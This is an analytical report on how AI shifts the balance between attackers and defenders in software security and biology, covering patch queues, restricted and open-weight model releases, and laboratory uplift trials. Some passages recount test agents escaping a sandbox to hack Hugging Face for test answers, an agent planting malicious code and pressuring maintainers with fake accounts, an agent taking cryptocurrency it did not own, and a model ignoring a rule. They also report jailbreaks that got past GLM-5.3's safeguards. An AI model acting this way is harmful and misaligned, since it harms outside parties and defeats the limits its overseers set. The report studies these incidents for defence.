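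Other organizations may not keep up so well, because *r* can fall when *x* rises. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats repairs as a queue. If AI finds flaws faster than staff can check and fix them, the queue grows, and dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Suppose defenders can fix only 30 flaws in time, however many they find. The number of usable attacks then rises from 9 to 35 to 63 as the share of flaws each side finds rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, and the last figure is higher than any in the table.

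Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems in which AI had sped up discovery eightfold. Doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60% gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. Faghani suggests in the abstract that weakening connections can work better than faster repair in networks with a few busy hubs, but faster repair did better in this network, which had such hubs. Faghani assumed the inputs instead of measuring them at real companies, so the direction of the results matters more than the scores.

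Finding flaws can also be a bottleneck, as well as repairing them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers multiplying around each unpatched flaw. In that model, fast patching is not enough if attackers multiply faster than defenders find flaws. New code also keeps adding flaws, so defenders never finish finding and fixing them. They do better if they check code before they ship it, because users then don't have to install patches for the flaws caught.

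The formula also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use the same AI model, they may find mostly the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this overlap to favor defenders. In the extreme case, where attackers find nothing that defenders have missed, attackers have no usable attacks if *r* = 1. But if *r* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.9, they still have 45, only slightly fewer than the 49.5 in the table.

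The LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* roughly estimates *x* at 70–80%, the share of severe flaws that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found in the code they reviewed. That would be past the turning point if every fix arrived in time. But the post expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who delays installing it becomes an easier target. With *x* and *r* both at 0.5, if attackers learned from every fix, the number of usable attacks would rise from 37.5 to 50.

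### Why publishing can help with software and hurt with viruses

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Some researchers objected that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. They took these arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually publish it after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that the arguments work for software flaws because of features that other fields may lack.

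Publication gives attackers little if they would have learned the same thing anyway or cannot use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Ready-made tools extend this group to people with much less skill, and an AI model that carries out the steps itself extends it further. Defenders benefit if publication brings in more people to work on a solution, a good solution exists, and it is easy to distribute.

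Most of these points favor publishing software flaws. Attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw on their own, programmers can often write a fix within weeks, and many programs update themselves over the internet. The case for publication is weaker for some biological viruses. Scientists have never developed an effective HIV vaccine, so publishing a way to make a virus that was equally hard to vaccinate against would do little to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe say publication could still be worthwhile if scientists could develop a treatment reasonably quickly.

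Two of their other examples show what can go wrong for defenders. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The fix meant replacing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Publishing a uranium centrifuge design in the 1960s would have created a different problem, because knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build better bunkers.

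Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask themselves what they would like the whole field to do, but researchers who do this still cannot make a rival laboratory cooperate.

Their framework is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a single discovery. The same model may help a programmer repair a browser and help a terrorist understand a virus. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) likewise say in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that a system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another.

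### What tips a field one way or the other

Six factors account for much of the difference between software and pandemic pathogens.

| Factor | Software | Pandemic pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and speed of repair | Often days or weeks for phones and browsers; slow or impossible for much industrial equipment | Usually months or years for a vaccine; some viruses have none |
| Whether one success suffices | One break-in usually harms one organization, though some malicious programs spread | One release can start an outbreak that spreads by itself |
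| Who moves first | Defenders can check code before they ship it | Attackers choose the pathogen, but defenders can prepare general protection |
| Whether defenders can use the same tool | Yes, since finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it | Partly; knowing how to make a virus may not help to stop it |
| Attribution | Difficult | Difficult; an outbreak may look natural |
| Unequal defenders | Poorer organizations stay exposed after richer ones are safe | An outbreak in a badly prepared country can reach every other |

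The software column includes both systems that are easy to patch and systems that are not, a distinction Schneier and Raghavan (2026) draw in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*. They think AI will probably favor defenders eventually, especially for phones, browsers and major internet services, but that there may be a few years of constant hacks first. Cars, electrical transformers and refrigerators are on the internet too, and nobody will patch all of them fast enough. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting a frequently updated firewall between unpatchable equipment and the internet. This is a useful correction to the flaw-and-patch model, since a firewall can stop an attack even if the flaw remains.

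Spreading the capability to make pathogens mostly favors attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but one of their conditions is that defenders can cover every point of attack. Vaccines can't meet that condition, because defenders cannot prepare one for every virus that somebody might make. Masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne pathogens at once, including unidentified ones. If such protection became good and cheap enough to use everywhere, the balance could shift toward defenders. An attacker also has to make and release an actual virus, and laboratory trials are needed to find out how much AI helps with that.

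Attribution can deter attacks, since a criminal or government that expects victims to identify it may decide not to try. Unequal resources affect how many attacks succeed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes "trailing-edge" organizations, which run old systems on small budgets and can make little use of AI defenses, even though their attackers use AI. The paper applies the same reasoning to countries, which may lose access to defensive AI because of its price or another government's export rules. Such inequality could be harmful, since in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), successful exploits rise disproportionately when only the attackers use AI.

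Small organizations have also had some protection that the table does not show, because skilled attackers have limited time and mostly spend it on valuable targets. The LessWrong post notes that about 4,000 of the software flaws published in 2025 were rated "critical", while the US cybersecurity agency added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. The author attributes most of this gap to a shortage of attackers' time. Not every critical flaw is practical to exploit, and the agency cannot know of every attack, so the true gap may be smaller. But if the explanation is even partly right, cheap AI that writes and runs attacks could do a lot of harm without finding any new flaws.

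### How AI's help to defenders could reverse

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) argues that AI had so far helped cyber defenders on balance. A defender has to protect a whole network around the clock, while an attacker can succeed with one break-in. Automated tools reduce this disadvantage because they can watch billions of events at once and respond as fast as an attack unfolds. Defenders can also share what they learn about threats, which attackers who work in secret often can't do. Withers spends more of the report on ways this could reverse, and explains that this is because a reversal would be serious, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

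One possible cause is the cost of running the best models. Suppose a thorough check costs $10,000 per program and a company uses 2,000 programs. Checking them all would cost $20 million, while an attacker could check just one for $10,000. According to Withers, the price of a given level of AI ability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, the company's bill would fall to $200,000 after two years. Cheap models, including open-weight ones, therefore help defenders with this problem. But by then a well-funded attacker could spend $10,000 on a newer model and find flaws that the company's cheaper check had missed.

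Another danger is that AI could automate whole attacks. Sophisticated operations have needed months of preparation and thousands of hours of skilled work, which makes them hard to time for the start of a war. AI could remove much of that delay. It could also run an operation inside a network without the regular outside instructions that defenders often use to detect intruders. In September 2025, Withers considered a fully autonomous hacker speculative. Models have since completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack, though on a network with no defenders watching.

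Unreliable AI also hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose tool fails can often try again, but a hospital whose tool blocks the wrong computers may have to stop treating patients. Faster attacks push defenders to install fixes automatically, with less time to test them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread disruption, even though no attacker was involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that critical industries find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to assure their quality.

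Like Bernardi and colleagues, Withers sees value in releasing powerful tools in phases. How much a phased release achieves depends partly on whether stronger models find every flaw that weaker ones do. If they do, defenders with the strongest model can fix everything that an older open-weight model would reveal. If weaker models sometimes find flaws that stronger ones miss, attackers can still benefit from a model that is months behind. Withers wants evaluators to test which is the case.

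Withers also wants the US government to fund research that specifically helps defenders, such as AI that proves mathematically that a program has certain security properties. But better tools for finding flaws would not be enough unless developers also had a reason to act on the findings. In 2007, the nonprofit MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" types of software flaw that developers could easily detect, and most of them are still among the weaknesses that MITRE calls stubborn.

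Withers calls the balance "not predetermined". Corsi and colleagues take a similar view and list six things that shape it: what a system can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the political and social setting. Developers and governments can influence most of these. But Corsi and colleagues do not measure the six or say how much weight each deserves, so a government can use their list to decide what to examine but not whether to allow a release.

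### Whether "the balance" is too coarse a notion

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies, argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) that the offense-defense balance in cyberspace makes sense only for specific operations between specific adversaries with specific goals. In her view, it depends on what each side spends and stands to gain, and on how well an organization manages its systems. She attributes most failures of cyber defense up to 2017 to poor management.

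Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Breaking into computers is fairly cheap, but causing controlled physical damage requires detailed knowledge of the machinery. Engineers never write some of this knowledge down, and a model cannot supply that part. However, Slayton also found that skilled labor was the main cost on both sides, and AI has made many kinds of skilled computer work much cheaper since 2017. Her cost estimate for Stuxnet may therefore not hold for a similar attack now.

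Her objection is strong against anyone who simply says that AI favors attackers or defenders. It is weaker against Garfinkel and Dafoe, who prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Glaser and Kaufmann thought critics exaggerated how hard the balance was to measure, but they were writing about capturing territory, which is much easier to define than success in cyberspace.

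*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean toward the view that cyberspace favors attackers but have reached no consensus. The paper instead examines how AI might shift the balance, whatever it is now. That question is easier to answer for a particular change. For example, faster delivery of fixes helps defenders whether or not attackers have the overall advantage.

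Deciding whether to publish a model's weights still requires weighing its separate effects against each other. A developer might know that its model would make browsers safer and water systems more vulnerable, but it cannot publish the weights for browsers alone. A small chance of a pandemic could outweigh a large improvement in software security.

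## What attackers and defenders have done with cyber-capable models

Events in software security already provide some evidence on these predictions. Since April 2026, selected defenders have had AI models that can find serious flaws and turn them into exploits (working attacks), and since late August anyone has been able to download such a model. Defenders have found flaws much faster than they can fix them. Attacks run largely by AI have also begun, but reports often don't identify the model, so it's hard to say how much open-weight models have contributed.

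### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The project began with about 50 organizations, and Anthropic added about 150 more on June 2 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

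Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

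It gave more detail about the open-source software it scanned itself. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table shows what had happened to those by May 22.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by human experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
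| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The maintainers, often volunteers, had patched 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged adding to the load on an overworked system. Some maintainers, already flooded with poor bug reports written by AI, asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws still waiting for a patch, so the typical wait is probably longer.

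The backlog remained as the project approached its fifth month, when Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The number of suspected flaws had risen to 26,153, but only 2,736 were in the ledger, with 202 marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Even the higher figure is under 2% of the suspected flaws, though that percentage is a little unfair to the maintainers because nobody had told them about most of the flaws. Of the 2,298 flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, about 9% were marked as fixed in the ledger.

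Garrity also doubts Anthropic's statement that 91.4% of the findings it checks are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. But those 247 are 9% of the ledger, which is close to the error rate Anthropic reports, though the proportion may rise as maintainers examine the rest. His evidence on severity is stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If Claude also rated the partners' flaws and overrated their severity to the same degree, the number of serious flaws would be closer to 5,600 than the 10,000 reported.

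The security expert Bruce Schneier was more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But the secrecy means outsiders have to take much of the evidence for Glasswing's success from the company that runs it.

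Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and he may be right. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security company Aisle claimed to beat Mythos in several tests. Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in building exploits, where CAISI gave it nearly three times GLM-5.2's score. Restricting access therefore probably denied attackers more help with building exploits than with finding bugs.

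### The break-in at Hugging Face

Writing for SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, Rob T. Lee described the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could build exploits. It had made both models less likely to refuse such work and put them in an environment with almost no connection to the outside. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that connection, escaped, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

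The intrusion lasted about four days. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected it, and the company contained it before OpenAI made contact. Staff later rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure because the attacking agents had left test code that looked exactly like real malware.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the staff investigated what the intruder had done. They first sent the logs to leading models on commercial services, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and this analysis did not send any of the stolen passwords and keys in the logs outside the company.

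Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that David Sacks wrote that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones will do. He was right that the safeguards impaired the log analysis. But the attackers were American models whose refusals had been reduced, so the incident is a poor argument for removing limits in general. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, called open source the fastest way to give every defender the capabilities that attackers have.

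The responders did not need the strongest model. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. A government could therefore restrict the weights of the best hacking models and still leave investigators with a useful tool, as long as older open-weight models remained legal. But a ban on all Chinese open-weight models would have taken GLM-5.2 away from Hugging Face's American staff during an attack.

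Vetted access would have only partly solved the problem. Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program that lifts some safeguards for security professionals, and OpenAI had made its specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June. An approved team might well have been able to use these models to analyze its logs. But it would have needed approval before the attack and would have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company. If Hugging Face had chosen OpenAI's service, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose models were attacking it, before it knew who the attacker was.

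Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, advises security teams to test a capable open-weight model before they need one. In his words, "An exception process is not a fallback." This is good advice for a company with Hugging Face's hardware and staff, but a small clinic would need a security company to do this for it.

Hugging Face passed its complaint on to the providers. The main obstacle remained in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic both required organizations to register before using their models with the strongest exploit skills (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). An organization that had not registered before an attack would have had much the same problem as Hugging Face.

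### Attackers whose model is unknown

Earlier in July, the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in the real world, according to Forlini. Ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. Sysdig named the attacker Jadepuffer and soon found a second version that went after trained AI models on company networks. These models are tempting targets because they are expensive to train and may have no backup. The post-mortem that Lee co-wrote calls the Hugging Face break-in the first publicly documented case of a fully autonomous attack. The two claims to be first are hard to reconcile, but by late July AI had carried out at least two real attacks with little or no human direction.

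Forlini does not say which model ran Jadepuffer, so the case can't be counted for or against open weights. It is also unclear whether an August attack on Taiwan's government used an open-weight model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at Dream had found that the attack used "open-source AI agents". But open-source agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and act over many steps, can often run on either open-weight or closed models.

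Investigators are also likely to identify closed models more often than open ones. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued in June that attackers who use a closed model take a risk, because the developer's logs can later expose their methods and targets. An attacker who runs GLM-5.2 on eight data-center processors in a warehouse leaves no such record. More of the known cases do involve closed models. The hacker in Addis Ababa used Claude and GPT-5.2, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. But if open models leave less evidence, closed models would appear more often in the known cases even if criminals mostly used open ones.

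Saxe gives no example of an attack with GLM-5.2. He predicts that criminals will sell each other private access to open models, as they already do with stolen passwords, and that automated attacks will probably take off before the end of 2026. One of his readers wondered why criminals had not already switched to DeepSeek's V4 models, and guessed that large models are still hard to run privately, while criminals who rent them from a hosting company again risk being monitored. If so, hosting companies that keep records may deter some attackers even after a model's release, until smaller models become good enough.

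### GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by having it practice in controlled environments. It announced the model on August 14, gave selected security partners early access, and held back the weights for two weeks. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored 84.5% in the company's own tests on CyberGym, which measures the ability to find known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It was well behind at building exploits, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench to Mythos 5's 78.0%. On a third test, it completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

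Open-weight models had still improved very fast at building exploits. CAISI measured Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench in July, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Weeks later, Z.ai reported a score for GLM-5.3 close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai ran its own test, which may have differed in its details from CAISI's.

Anthropic published its analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a month after the model's weights came out. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts and that Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference that could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, but not Mythos 5, which came out in June. The GLM-5.3 weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which fits the lag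 of four to seven months that AISI had measured for weaker models.

Fasano and colleagues also got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and that copies of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed were already circulating online.

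Anthropic sells a competing product and had predicted that such a model would arrive, so it had reasons to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. Z.ai had a reason to make it look capable, which would bias its results in the same direction. The two companies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. CAISI sells no models, though it belongs to a government that competes with China over AI. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI published its own assessment on September 17, twelve days before Anthropic's, and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

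In a further test, the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, but never completed the other ten. It moved between machines, found other routes when one failed, and wrote its own tools to extract the target data. Irregular called this its strongest result so far for an open-weight model, and had seen closed models begin to make similar progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

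In a separate test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had made some use of code it remembered from training. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers forbade it. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by noticing what changed, but this doesn't work for a flaw that was already in the original. Tests of this kind may therefore overstate how well a model finds previously unknown flaws. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so the problem does not necessarily make GLM-5.3 look better than its rivals.

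Z.ai says its GLM models have also found 2,436 flaws outside tests, in 269 open-source projects including the Linux kernel, and it rates more than 1,000 of them high or critical. It also offers to scan projects for their open-source maintainers. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. But finding more flaws does little for defenders who have no time to fix the ones they already know about, and Z.ai's reports go to many volunteers like those who asked Anthropic to slow down.

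### Black October

One of the most serious disclosures of "Black October" in 2026 was php2shell, a pair of roughly ten-year-old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) reports that researchers found the flaws with the help of AI models, but does not name the models. It is therefore unclear whether any of them, or any models that attackers later used against PHP, were open-weight.

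The name "Black October" covers both software flaws and actual attacks. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) traces part of the discussion to a popular Reddit thread that mixed flaws in PHP, GitLab and Node.js with break-ins at hosting companies and data thefts. Some incidents had nothing to do with the newest models. Attackers tampered with the update servers of the backup program AOMEI Backupper between April and July, before anyone could download GLM-5.3. If defenders found and reported most of the newly published flaws, some of the increase in published flaws is good news.

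Lake's list of October incidents also includes misbehavior by closed models during tests or research, though not all of it happened that month. In July, a Claude Mythos 5 agent that could not solve one of AISI's tests within the rules tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. It then used fake accounts to pressure the maintainers to accept it, but they refused. AISI now plans to keep such tests off the internet while it improves its safeguards. An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own to pay fees for a coding task, although the coins had little real value.

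Keeping these models' weights private would not have prevented either incident, because the people running the agents already had permission to use the models. Isolating the tests might have prevented the incidents. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant whom Lake interviewed, wants all such testing done on computers with no internet connection, and wants companies to face criminal charges when their AI breaks into other people's systems.

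### Nathan Lambert's change of view

On October 6, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that people had greatly exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but saw them as an acceleration of an existing problem. He also pointed out that the people who warned of disaster had made a falsifiable prediction.

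The October disclosures came soon afterward, and Lambert returned to the question on October 30. He largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous about it" and stressed that he was not a security expert. He still thought some warnings had gone too far, such as podcaster Rob Wiblin's remark that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". But he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability, and he was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software.

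Lambert's best argument is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The research institute Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. That is a serious result, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and then make money from the files. Better models also help with some of these steps. Saxe, for example, expects them to hold long, convincing conversations with scam victims.

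The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weaker evidence than Lambert suggested. Glasswing's partners had been repairing their software for almost five months by then, so the release does not show what an April leak would have done. But Anthropic's figures show only a few hundred repairs in open-source projects, so the head start can't explain all of the calm. The period was also short. The AOMEI tampering started in April and reports of the attack were circulating in October, so an attack that began in September might also stay hidden for months.

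Black October does not settle the question either, because neither Lambert nor Lake connects the disclosures to an open-weight model in particular. Lambert also mentions a large suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of the month, but he gives it little weight because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them. A large attack that investigators traced to GLM-5.3 or one of its modified copies would be much stronger evidence against his view.

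### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

How quickly people fix a flaw depends heavily on who owns the code. Volunteers had patched 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported, while companies using its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. The companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Anthropic says much of the difference arises because a company can fix its own code directly, while an outsider has to report the flaw and wait for a maintainer. Large software makers are also patching faster. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

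Attackers can exploit a flaw within days of its patch. GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, patched a critical flaw on August 17. SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reported that attackers began exploiting it about two days after its disclosure. They did not need GLM-5.3's weights, which were not yet public. The US cybersecurity agency CISA went from seeing no attacks involving php2shell to confirming them in five days. On October 26, it gave civilian federal agencies until October 29 to fix their systems.

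These times are short compared with the 45 days or so that researchers often wait after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. Waiting does not help much if attackers can find the flaw from the patch alone. In terms of the flaw-and-patch model, AI has raised the share of flaws that people find, but the share of fixes that arrive in time may be falling.

Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has so far made old flaws easier to find and exploit but hasn't sped up the defense. He thinks this could be temporary, because an AI running alongside a website might one day install urgent patches by itself without interrupting the service. For now, Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings and a second login step besides the password.

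The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders almost five months before a model with similar exploit skills was free to download. Around the end of that period, about 90% of the suspected flaws from Anthropic's scan of open-source software had still not reached a maintainer. Anthropic says the slowest step was checking each finding by hand. With more reviewers and more paid maintainers to receive their reports, defenders could have fixed more flaws in that time.

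## What trials of AI help in biology have found

Evidence on AI and hacking comes partly from real attacks and repairs, but biology has almost no comparable record. Researchers rely instead on tests of models and trials with volunteers, and the two give different impressions. Luca Righetti writes in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, Righetti helped run the largest laboratory trial so far. Novices who could use o3 and similar models completed the main set of tasks no more often than novices who could not.

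### How a trial measures uplift

The best way to compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet is to assign them to the two groups at random. In a large enough trial, the groups should then be about equally able and motivated, so a big difference in success is probably due to the AI. The comparison group needs the internet because much biology is already on Wikipedia, on YouTube and in published papers.

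Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they look for harmless tasks that need similar skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) write that such a task must be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong, resemble something an attacker would need to do, and have an outcome that an instrument can measure. Dividing the task into separate stages helps, because someone who fails at one can still try the next. The task should also be hard without AI, because if nearly everyone in the group with only internet access succeeds, the AI group has little room to do better.

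In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three people in the AI group and one in the internet-only group finished on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favor about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so some may have got further than they would have alone.

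While preparing the pilot, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based model in the final study seemed to avoid this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim more for detailed records of where people succeed and fail than for statistical significance. That is sensible with ten participants, but a government deciding about a model also needs to know roughly how large the effect is, which takes a much bigger trial.

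### The Active Site trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial between June and August 2025. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site calls it the largest and longest in-person randomized trial in the field. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks.

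Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-six people could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The team registered its main measure in advance, so it could not choose a more favorable one afterward.

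The five tasks represented the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site used a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that their products would not combine into anything dangerous. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
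|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Among all participants, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group led 80% to 63% on that task, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But with five tasks and two ways of counting participants, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

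On the main measure, completing the whole sequence, four people in the AI group succeeded, compared with five in the internet group. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time. The trial gives no sign that AI helped, but it is also weak evidence that AI did not help. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

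The interval is so wide because a few people could have reversed the result. Three more successes would have brought the AI group to 9.1%, about 38% above the internet group's rate. If AI really doubled the completion rate, from 4% to 8%, one would expect about six completions with AI and three without, but the AI group would still finish behind by chance in roughly one trial out of ten. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected.

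The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is useful evidence against a very large effect, at least for those models and users. But the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it relies on the tasks being similar enough to combine.

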